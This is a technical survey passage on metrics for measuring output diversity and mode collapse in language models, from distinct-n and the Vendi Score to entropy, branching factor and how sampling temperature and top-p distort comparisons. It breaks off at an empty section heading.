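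Truncation discards any repetition near the end of an answer, such as a stock closing line. It also requires recomputing all scores when a new model writes shorter answers. Random sampling avoids the first problem. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) draws 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's outputs before computing distinct-n. Because C is the same for every model, N can be compared directly, with no assumption about how often each word occurs. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) averages the ratio over ten random samples of 20,000 tokens. The spread among such samples also roughly indicates how noisy the ratio is.

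One can also plot the number of distinct words against the amount of text, as *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* does. If one model's curve lies above another's at every length, their ranking does not depend on how much text is counted.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) computes the ratio in a short window that slides along the text and averages the results. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) uses a window of 25 tokens. A window this short is suitable for checking whether a single answer repeats itself, but it is a poor choice for measuring mode collapse because it seldom covers two answers and so misses a phrase that occurs once in each. Guo and colleagues rejected moving averages for this reason.

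### Sentence structure

Shaib and colleagues found Llama-2 summaries that began "American conductor Marin Alsop has become" and "England striker Andy Cole has warned". These openings share only the word "has" but follow the same grammatical pattern, which appeared in 42 of 500 summaries. To detect such templates, the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech and compressed the resulting sequence. This version of the compression ratio showed more differences between human and model text than any other score they tried.

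Guo and colleagues measured sentence structure in more detail. They used a parser to turn each sentence into a tree that shows which word depends on which, with each word labeled only by its part of speech. They then measured the distance between every pair of trees with a graph-comparison method, and defined syntactic diversity as the average distance.

They applied this and distinct-n, averaged over phrases of one to three words, to six models on five tasks, with one output per input. When continuing stories, the models scored 52 to 57 on lexical diversity, while human writers scored 59. The gap in syntactic diversity was wider, as the models scored 53 to 58 and humans scored 65. More than 99 percent of the models' sentence structures fell within the human range, but the models covered only 35 to 75 percent of the structures that humans used.

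Lexical and syntactic diversity had a correlation of only 0.13 across models and tasks, so neither can be used as a measure of the other. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested used more varied words than journalists did, but all of them used less varied syntactic constructions.

The human baseline also depends on which text is used. On everyday dialogues scripted for English learners, every model Guo and colleagues tested had higher lexical diversity than the human text.

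### Same words, different meanings

Lexical metrics work best for testing claims that a model reuses stock phrases, because anyone can list the phrases and check. StableLM, for example, wrote "The article also notes that" in 41 of 500 summaries. Shaib and colleagues found such patterns less common in the source articles than in the summaries, so the models had not simply copied them.

These metrics do not measure whether two wordings mean the same thing. "The firm cut 50 jobs" and "Fifty people lost their posts at that company" have no word in common, so they get a distinct-1 of 1.0, the highest possible score. "The court upheld the ban" and "The court overturned the ban" get 0.5, although they contradict each other. A model that rewords one idea 16 times can therefore score well on every metric in this family. Guo and colleagues found such a mismatch in instruction-tuned models, which had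 a richer vocabulary than their base models but a narrower range of meanings.

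## Measuring differences in meaning

To tell a new answer from a reworded one, a metric needs a judgement of whether two texts mean the same thing. That judgement can come from an embedding model, a classifier that detects contradictions, or people who label pairs of answers. The metric must then combine the judgements about many pairs into one score for the whole set. How it combines them also matters, because two metrics can start from the same judgements and rank sets differently by diversity.

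### Average embedding distance

Embedding models place texts with similar meanings close together. To score K answers to a prompt, one computes an embedding for each answer, takes the cosine similarity of every pair and averages:

embedding distance = 1 − average cosine similarity over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, pointed out that any similarity score for two sentences can be turned into a diversity score for a set by averaging it over all pairs and reversing the sign. Sixteen answers, for example, give 120 pairs. Tevet and Berant used embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to compare whole sentences.

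The score depends on the embedding model. Unrelated texts rarely have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, and their typical similarity varies between models. A distance of 0.3 in one paper therefore can't be compared with 0.3 in another unless both used the same embedding model.

### Contradiction and entailment

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses an NLI classifier to score the diversity of sets of chatbot replies. The classifier compares every pair in both directions, since "a poodle is asleep" entails "a dog is asleep" but not the reverse. Each contradiction adds 1, each entailment subtracts 1, and a neutral result adds nothing. Five replies need 20 comparisons, so their score can range from −20 to 20.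 A second version replaces each 1 with the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

Suppose someone asks whether a film was good, and the replies are "I loved it", "I liked it a lot" and "I hated it". If the classifier labels the two positive replies as entailing each other, they contribute −2. Each positive reply contradicts the negative one in both directions, which adds 4, so the total is 2.

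This metric suits questions on which people take sides. It works less well for recipes or holiday plans, because two different recipes don't contradict each other, so they score 0. Stasaski and Hearst tried counting neutral pairs as different, but that lowered the metric's correlation with known differences in content from 0.59 to 0.24. They also found that the number of entailments alone correlated with human ratings of diversity at −0.65, about as strongly as the full score (0.63), while the number of contradictions correlated at only 0.46. So the metric may work mainly because it detects repetition.

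NLI diversity scores are harder to interpret for long texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applied the measure to stories by Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The tuned versions still scored above 1.0 on the study's own scale, although their stories had become closer in meaning by other measures. The study concludes that the stories remained logically distinct. But two stories with the same plot contradict each other if the heroine is a widow in one and married in the other, so a high score may reflect only incidental details.

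### The Vendi Score

Ecologists often describe the diversity of a forest by its effective number of species, which is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Four equally common species give 4, and a forest with one dominant species and a few stray trees of others gives a number just above 1. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended this idea to items that are partly alike. For K answers the calculation has four steps:

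1. Write the similarity of every pair into a K × K matrix, with 1 on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by K.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K of the result. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares. (This requires a positive semidefinite similarity matrix, which cosine similarity always gives.)
4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp( −λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂ − … − λ_K ln λ_K )

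The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if no two have anything in common.

An example shows how this differs from the mean distance. Suppose a model gives the answers A, A, B and B, and A has nothing in common with B. Two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the average similarity is 1/3 and the mean distance is 0.667. If another model gives four different answers and every pair has a similarity of 1/3, the mean distance is also 0.667.

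| | Two identical pairs | Four related answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Eigenvalues | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Vendi Score | 2.00 | 3.46 |

The average distance between answers can be the same for a set that repeats two answers and a set of four related answers. The Vendi Score distinguishes these sets, which matters to a user who wants four options.

Mean distance also rises more slowly as variety grows. In a large sample of equally common, unrelated answers, it is 0.5 for two different answers, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. If a model drops from eight answers to four, its mean distance falls by only 14 percent, while its Vendi Score halves.

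The Vendi Score's "effective number" is not a literal count of different answers. For 16 different answers, the score is about 7.1 if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and about 1.8 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9, which can happen when long answers share a topic and a format. Researchers can still compare two models' scores if the embeddings and the number of answers are the same.

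### How duplicates should count

In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues object that the Vendi Score lacks what they call the twin property, which requires that adding an exact copy of an existing item leave diversity unchanged. For example, a set of one A and one B has a Vendi Score of 2.00, but adding two more copies of A lowers it to 1.75.

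The objection is reasonable for a dataset, where a copy doesn't change which ideas are present. It is much weaker for mode collapse, which concerns how often a model gives each answer. Suppose one model gives A eight times and B eight times, and another gives A fifteen times and B once. Their Vendi Scores are 2.00 and 1.26, and their mean distances are 0.53 and 0.13. Any score with the twin property would be the same for both models. Limbeck and colleagues' own measure, based on a geometric quantity called magnitude, also requires a set without duplicates, so anyone applying it to a collapsed model would first have to remove the repeated answers that show the collapse.

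*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores with a parameter, called the order, that controls how sensitive the score is to rare answers. The standard score has order 1. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. The infinite-order score is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue. In the example above, it equals 2 for both sets, so it cannot distinguish repeated answers from related ones either.

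### Counting answers a user would find different

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, sorted answers into groups instead of measuring distances. Two answers belong to different groups only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same answer. (For computer programs, one can test equivalence more directly by running them on the same inputs.)

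The team labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. To score a model, they take its answers one at a time and compare each with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. An answer joins the first group that the classifier accepts as equivalent, or starts a new group if the classifier accepts none. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers.

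They wrote 100 prompts in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many correct answers, creative writing and matters of opinion. They selected another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models released in 2024 and early 2025 each answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1.

A second score, utility, takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which the team set to 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier group is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality u, a rating from 1 to 10 derived from a reward model:

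utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × [sum over new answers of pⁱ⁻¹ × u_i]

where i is the answer's position. Ten different answers rated 8 have a utility of 8. If the model repeats its first answer nine times, the utility falls to about 1.8. Ten different answers rated 3 have a utility of 3, slightly less than two different answers rated 8 followed by eight repeats.

| Model | Groups among 10 answers | Utility |
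|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Asked to name the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that Zhang and colleagues printed. When eight of the researchers answered the same question, each named a different car. Zhang and colleagues stress that larger models are often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. This pattern holds exactly for Gemma 2 but only roughly for Llama. The smallest Llama model has the most groups of all 20 models but low utility, so many of its extra answers were probably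 poor.

Because all 20 models had already been tuned for conversation, the benchmark shows how little variety a user gets, but not how much the tuning removed. Some models could still give more varied answers. When the team kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the diversity of the eight authors. Asking for unique answers in the system prompt helped only slightly.

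The main weakness of this measure is the classifier. Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy on the 100 test pairs as 79 percent in the main text but 71 percent in the appendix. Errors at these rates could distort the counts considerably. If the classifier separated 20 percent of equivalent pairs and merged 20 percent of different ones, independently each time, a model that always gives the same answer would average about 2.0 groups out of ten, and a model with ten different answers would average about 5.5. Some real scores lie outside this range, so errors on easy pairs, such as near-identical texts, must be rarer than this example assumes. Still, a difference of a few tenths between two models may reflect classifier errors more than a difference in the models' diversity.

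### Checking the metrics against people

Testing a metric requires sets of answers with a known level of diversity. Tevet and Berant made such sets in two ways and measured the rank correlation between each metric and the known level.

In the decoding test, language models wrote ten answers to each prompt at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and the temperature served as the known level of diversity. In the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. When asked what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, a worker's varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. The workers did this for story endings, replies to Reddit comments and completions of three-word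 prompts, with 200 sets for each task.

The table shows the correlations for the Reddit replies. The NLI figures come from Stasaski and Hearst, who used the same data. BERTScore measures similarity by matching the embeddings of individual words.

| Metric | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
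| NLI diversity, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Embedding distance was the best of Tevet and Berant's automatic metrics at detecting content diversity, but it was less accurate than human ratings on all three tasks. With the best possible cut-off, it correctly classified 90 percent of the story endings, 79 percent of the replies and 81 percent of the completions, compared with 95, 81 and 89 percent for human ratings. The difference for replies is small, and Stasaski and Hearst report overlapping confidence intervals for embedding distance, NLI diversity and the human ratings. The gap was wider on a harder collection that Tevet and Berant designed so that word counts would not help. On its replies, human ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with content diversity, and embedding distance had a correlation of 0.6.

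Human ratings also have faults. In pilot studies, people gave low diversity ratings to sets of varied but poor answers, so the final questionnaire had them rate quality separately and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. They also struggled with more than ten answers at once. When raters judged the similarity of pairs and their ratings were averaged, the correlation with temperature was 0.74, compared with 0.81 when raters judged the whole set. The comparison is inexact because the pairwise version used five replies per set instead of ten, but the result is consistent with the loss of information from averaging over pairs in the example of the two sets.

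These tests used short texts, mostly single sentences, so they cannot show whether such metrics work poorly on longer answers, as Kirk and colleagues suspect.

### Why a response to temperature is weak evidence

In the table, distinct-n has the highest correlation with temperature and the lowest with content. A higher temperature makes every token less predictable, which changes the wording before it changes the ideas. In one of Tevet and Berant's examples, a man wakes to a smell of burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At temperature 0.25, four of the five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "Several shells, the fire department came just in time," which tells nearly the same story in different words.

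Varying the temperature is an easy way to test a new metric, but a metric that only counts unusual words will pass. Applied to a preference-tuned model, such a metric would miss when outputs merely reword a single idea, and it would show a large loss if the model stopped making odd word choices but kept all its ideas. The temperature test can also reject a good metric. Someone who relied on it would have rejected NLI diversity, which was at least as good as the other metrics at detecting differences in content.

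### How predictable each answer becomes

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures diversity without embeddings or a trained classifier. A base model reads a prompt and the answers to it one after another. If the answers have a lot in common, the later ones are easier to predict. The measure, a_n, is the surprise of the last answer given the earlier ones, in bits per byte of text, averaged over random orderings of the answers.

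Random characters would score very high, because nothing helps to predict them. The researchers therefore multiply by a coherence term C, which falls as the answers become less plausible to the base model when it reads each one alone:

D = C × a_n, with C = 2^(−h)

where h is the average surprise of an answer, in bits per byte, given only the prompt.

The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what kind of similarity to look for. A shared plot, joke or list format makes the next answer easier to predict, provided the base model recognizes the pattern.

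On Tevet and Berant's human-written sets, D's classification accuracy was 3.7 to 21 percent lower than that of embedding distance in all nine comparisons. Even these results may overstate D's accuracy, since Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark. They also found a flaw in the benchmark, which is that workers tended to choose dramatic endings to rephrase, and these are more surprising in themselves. Their experiments give another reason for caution about temperature, because on the replies a_n alone had a correlation of 0.92 with temperature and 0.27 with content.

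The coherence term does not always work as intended. In a test with artificial sets of answers, the researchers expected coherent answers of several kinds to score highest. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, those answers scored 0.19, while scrambled answers of several kinds scored 0.29.

They then applied the metric to OLMo-2-7B, an earlier Olmo model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Each checkpoint generated ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. The researchers cut the answers to each prompt to the same length and dropped prompts where this length was under 50 bytes, which left 189 of 300.

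| Stage | General instructions (150 prompts) | Zhang and colleagues' own prompts (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Diversity fell at every stage, and the largest drop came between the base model and SFT. This step accounted for about three-quarters of the total loss on the general instructions and nearly two-thirds on the other prompts. However, only the base model received prompts without a chat template, so the change in format may explain part of the drop.

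The formula has a second problem. If the answers share nothing, a_n equals h and the score D is h × 2^(−h), which cannot exceed about 0.53. The base model was already close to this maximum. D also changes with h alone. When h falls from 1.4 to 0.7 bits per byte, D drops from 0.53 to 0.43 even though the answers are no more alike than before. A tuned model could therefore appear less diverse just because it writes plainer sentences.

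The curve of surprise from the first answer to the last helps separate these effects. A gap between two models at the first answer reflects how predictable their individual answers are. If the gap then widens, one model's answers have more in common with each other than the other's do. On the general instructions, the curves of all three tuned checkpoints were below the base model's from the second answer onwards. Embedding distance and EAD also showed a loss of diversity on the same shortened answers, so the result does not depend on this formula alone.

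### How far apart groups of answers lie

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses the geometry of the embeddings differently, by tracking how answers join into groups as a distance threshold rises from zero. Any two answers closer than the threshold are linked, so every answer starts alone and all of them end up in a single group. In its basic form, the PLDiv score is the sum of the squared thresholds at which mergers happen, divided by four. Widely separated groups merge at higher thresholds and so contribute most of the score.

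With straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, PLDiv is 0.5 for the two pairs of identical answers in the Vendi example and 1.0 for the four related answers. It therefore also detects the difference that an average distance misses. But PLDiv has the twin property, so fifteen copies of A and one B score 0.5, the same as eight of each. For this reason, it should not be the only measure of mode collapse.

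This weakness showed up when Ba and colleagues compared PLDiv with the human ratings of Tevet and Berant's model-written answers. PLDiv did well on replies and completions but worse on story endings, where 58.1 percent of the sets contained exact duplicates. The correlation with the ratings rose after they deleted the duplicates. These answers came from the decoding test, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well PLDiv measures differences in content when the wording is held constant.

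Another experiment reduced diversity by known amounts. The researchers started with 400 varied instructions and replaced up to 75 percent of them with close neighbours of the rest. PLDiv had the highest correlation with the share of original instructions kept, ahead of the Vendi Score, distinct-n and self-BLEU.

They also took 90 problems with two different correct solutions and gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other. The basic PLDiv predicted the amount of replacement less well than the Vendi Score (R² of 0.21 against 0.32). A version that detects loops, which form when two solutions start and end at the same point but take different routes, reached 0.56. None of these experiments compared a model before and after preference tuning.

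### Patterns in stories

Stories on different subjects, like summaries of different posts, can be far apart in embedding space and still have the same structure. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticizes earlier work for counting repeated tokens or measuring embedding distances without specifying which properties of a narrative are worth preserving.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines two such properties: the emotional arc, which is the course of a story's mood from beginning to end, and the type of opening. Stories converged in both, even when the models had been trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those methods by lexical and embedding-based metrics, so a method can apparently score well on diversity even when its stories converge. The paper's preliminary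 diagnosis is that the stories converged because training exploited and amplified implicit preference signals.

Researchers can measure a pattern of this kind with the tools above by labeling each story with its arc and setting the similarity of two stories to 1 if their arcs match and to 0 if they don't. The Vendi Score then equals the exponential of the entropy of the labels. If 12 of 16 stories end in recovery from a setback and four end in decline, the effective number of arcs is 1.75, however different the subjects are. But someone must think of the pattern first, and must check that the labels are reliable.

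### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Metric | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers closer in meaning than before? | Embedding distance | A few repeated answers can score the same as many related ones |
| How many answers does the model effectively give, allowing for how often it gives each? | Vendi Score | The number depends on the similarity function |
| How many useful alternatives does a user get from ten tries? | Equivalence-class count | Classifier errors, and no allowance for how often each answer occurs |
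| Do the answers take different sides? | NLI diversity | Incidental contradictions in long texts |
| Do the answers share a pattern that nobody has named? | Conditional surprise | Plainer wording also lowers the score |
| How widely spread are the different answers, ignoring repeats? | PLDiv | Concentration on one answer can go unnoticed |
| Do stories share an arc or a type of opening? | Entropy of labels | Only patterns chosen in advance are measured |

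A reasonable minimum for claiming mode collapse is the Vendi Score and a count of equivalent answers, with a sample checked by hand. Embedding distance and the Vendi Score are usually computed from the same vectors, so a drop in both is weaker evidence than a drop in two metrics that rely on different judgements of similarity.

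## Sampling temperature and the model's own probabilities

All the metrics in the previous two sections score a sample of answers, and that sample depends on the sampling settings. The same temperature and top-p can affect a base model and a tuned model quite differently, so using the same settings for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The measured diversity loss depends partly on which settings the investigator chose.

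### One temperature, two models

If a model gives option i the probability p_i, sampling at temperature T replaces it with

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / [p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …]

At temperature 0.5 the formula squares every probability, and at temperature 2 it takes the square root of each. Dividing the results by their sum makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a base model assigns three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a tuned version assigns them 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The tuned probabilities are those of the base model at temperature 0.5, so sampling the tuned model at temperature 2 restores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In this case tuning has only sharpened the distribution, and anyone who controls the temperature can undo the loss of diversity.

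The table shows the effective number of options for each model when we sample both at the same temperature. This number is the exponential of the entropy.

| Temperature | Base | Tuned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 2.51 | 1.78 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 2.80 | 2.35 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 2.95 | 2.80 | 5% |

The loss ranges from 4 to 29 percent across the rows, even though both models stay the same. At very low temperatures both models nearly always produce their most probable option, and at very high temperatures both sample almost evenly from all the options, so the difference between them is largest in between. A loss measured at a single temperature, such as the one Kirk and colleagues measured at temperature 1, is one point on a curve of loss against temperature.

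Temperature never changes the ranking of the options. Suppose tuning had reversed the base model's ranking and given the same three options probabilities of 0.105, 0.237 and 0.658. At temperature 2 these become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The entropy now equals the base model's, but the most probable option is the one the base model chose least often. No temperature will restore the original distribution. A diversity score would still indicate a full recovery, so equal diversity does not show that the lost answers have come back.

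### Equal truncation is unequal treatment

Top-p adds a second distortion. In the example, a top-p of 0.6 keeps two of the base model's options, because the most likely one has a probability of only 0.5. It keeps just one of the tuned model's options, because the most likely one has a probability of 0.658. After rescaling, the base model samples from two options with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, while the tuned model gives the same answer every time. The loss in effective options is 48 percent, compared with 16 percent without truncation.

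The order of the two steps also matters. If the sampler applies temperature 2 to the tuned model and then applies top-p, two options remain, as in the base model. If it applies top-p first, only one option remains, so the temperature has no effect. A report should therefore state the order along with both values.

### Entropy of tokens and of whole answers

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can also measure their spread directly, without an embedding model or a classifier. The token entropy at step t is

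H_t = −Σ p(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) log p(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It depends on what the model has written so far. To get the entropy of whole answers, the chain rule adds up the steps, averaging each one over the texts that could precede it:

H(answer | x) = H(first token) + average H(second token, given the first) + …

For example, suppose a model begins a two-token answer with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. Only one token can follow A, while four equally likely tokens can follow B. The first token has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The second has 0 bits after A and 2 bits after B, or 0.8 bits on average. The whole answer therefore has an entropy of 1.77 bits, the same as a choice among about 3.4 equally likely answers.

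Real answers have too many possible beginnings for an exact average. Sampling answers, adding up the token entropies along each one and averaging the totals gives an unbiased estimate.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert the total into a number of choices per step, which they call the branching factor. For answers of N tokens it is

branching factor = exp( H(answer | x) / N )

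with the entropy in natural units. In the example it is 1.85, so each step offers as much choice as 1.85 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For long answers they save memory by using the average surprise of the tokens that the model actually drew, which approaches the average token entropy as answers grow longer. They also compute the entropy after truncation, so a step at which one token holds 90 percent of the probability counts as no choice at all. A branching factor is therefore a property of a model together with its sampling settings.

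The branching factor is an average per token, so it can rank two models differently than total entropy does, which also depends on answer length. A model that writes 50 tokens with a branching factor of 2 has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ effective answers, while one that writes 200 tokens with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 6.9 × 10¹⁵.

All of these measures count wordings, so the objection about the wedding stories applies to them too.

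### What happens to the probabilities after tuning

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the tuned models. The difference could be much larger at the first few tokens, where the branching factor fell from about 12 in the base model to about 1.2 in the tuned one. The tuned models received their prompts in a chat template, so the format may explain some of the difference.

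The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in base and tuned models alike, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When the team replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. This suggests that it falls because the model is conditioning on more of its own text. Token entropy averaged over whole answers therefore tends to be lower for the model that writes longer answers, so a fair comparison uses the same positions in both models' answers.

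A tuned model's opening words may account for much of its low diversity. In another experiment, Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of the text, but a small tuned model supplied one word wherever the base model's top token had a low probability. The small model's words came mostly near the start, and the branching factor dropped. Yang and colleagues infer that tuning mainly steers a model toward narrow sets of continuations already present in the base model. However, the small model intervened exactly where the base model was least certain, so the design may have caused part of the drop.

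In the team's results for science questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, sampling settings strongly affect the comparison. The branching factors in the table are for temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9.

| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0, no top-p | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
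| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

At these settings, the base models' branching factors are only 2 or 3 percent higher than the tuned models'. The two- to fivefold figure came from different tasks, so temperature may not explain the whole change. Still, measuring only at temperature 0.6 on these questions would suggest that tuning barely affects the branching factor.

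The accuracy columns also show that each base model lost more accuracy than its tuned version under the same change of settings, so equal temperatures do not mean an equal loss of quality. Yang and colleagues report that tuned models typically lose less than 10 percent, but the smaller tuned Llama lost 20 percent, slightly more than the large base model.

Small changes in the branching factor can also have large effects over many tokens. In a publicly released series of checkpoints, the team measured a branching factor of 4.05 for the base model on a story task, 2.35 after SFT and 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. The last step is a drop of only 8 percent, but over 100 tokens it reduces the effective number of answers by a factor of about 2,900. Many of the lost sequences will have been rewordings of the same story, so this factor is a poor measure of how many ideas were lost.

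The first token makes a cleaner test than the whole answer because its distribution depends only on the prompt, not on the answer's length or on which tokens were sampled. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) tracked first-token entropy in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, during training against a reward model after SFT. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. First-token entropy fell steadily over the epochs. Embedding distances between sampled answers also fell, for both meaning and style.

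Tomihari then split the training data by reward. After one epoch of reinforcement learning, first-token entropy averaged 1.516 for the high-reward data and 2.439 for the low-reward data. He takes this as a sign that entropy fell overall mainly because the model became more confident on high-reward data. Testing that explanation also requires each group's entropy before training, since the first token may already have been more predictable for the high-reward data. Entropy also varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 0.931 for the high-reward data and 1.278 for the low-reward data.

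His explanation is that the model's internal representations of different texts point in similar directions, so raising the probability of a rewarded token in one context tends to raise it in others too. Since the model is trained on answers it sampled itself, the tokens that gain probability are often those that were already likely.

How much a fall in first-token entropy matters depends on the task. The first token may be the whole answer when the task is to pick a random digit. But a model that is prompted for a story and starts every reply with "Sure" has a first-token entropy of zero, and it could still write very different stories.

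### Why a higher temperature often fails

In janus's test, a higher temperature made text-davinci-002's output incoherent without first making it varied. To see how this can happen, suppose that at one step a model assigns 90 percent probability to the most likely token, 1 percent to each of nine other good tokens, and the remaining 1 percent evenly across 100,000 tokens that would spoil the answer.

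| Temperature | Favourite | Nine other good tokens | Bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 12% | 61% |
| 2.0 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

As the temperature increases, the share of the nine alternatives rises at first and then falls. Each bad token remains very unlikely, but there are so many that together they account for most of the probability.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of shape calibration. The probabilities are too concentrated on a few good tokens and have a long tail that contains many bad ones. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of order calibration, in which some bad tokens rank above good ones. The model in the table has no ordering problem, so a sampler could keep only the top ten tokens and then use any temperature. When the ordering is bad, every cutoff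 either removes good tokens or lets in bad ones.

To study the trade-off, they define two quantities for a prompt with a set V of valid answers:

validity = total probability of the answers in V

diversity = exp(entropy of the model's distribution within V) / (number of answers in V)

Both have a maximum of 1. Their theorem on temperature assumes perfect ordering and probabilities that shrink by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If m is the number of steps with more than one valid choice, then any temperature that keeps validity at 1 − ε or more limits diversity to

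diversity ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

where c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches 0. At nearly perfect validity, then, each such step at least halves the diversity.

For example, ten steps with two valid tokens each allow 1,024 valid answers. If each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it, the two valid tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09. Each step is then valid 99 percent of the time, and the whole answer about 90 percent of the time. But the valid answers are only as varied as 21 equally likely ones. A higher temperature would make them more varied but would also make each step more likely to be invalid, and the errors would again build up over the ten steps.

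The team then tested the ordering in real models. They ranked the possible next tokens, appended each one to the text, let the model finish the answer and had another language model judge the result. In a story task with a Qwen3.5 model, the share of good tokens dropped sharply soon after the top ranks, but more good ones appeared far down the list. The trade-off worsened at the second and third tokens. From results on 14 models of several families and sizes, they conclude that poor ordering and shape are the main limit on diversity.

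They also measured how much variety is lost because of the bad ordering. When they allowed only tokens judged valid at the first two steps, embedding distance averaged 0.40. The best result from an ordinary cutoff was 0.33, and top-p reached 0.25, no better than unfiltered sampling. Each ordinary method was tested at its best temperature among those that kept at least 80 percent of the answers valid. The standard deviations are 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact differences.

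The ordering result was the opposite on an easier task, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state. The test used a cutoff based on the number of valid tokens at each step, but not on which tokens were valid. Validity and diversity both reached 1.0. So the model still ranked every valid option above the invalid ones, and the usual samplers failed because they lacked this count. The same cutoff fell short for random digits.

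### What the failure says about tuning

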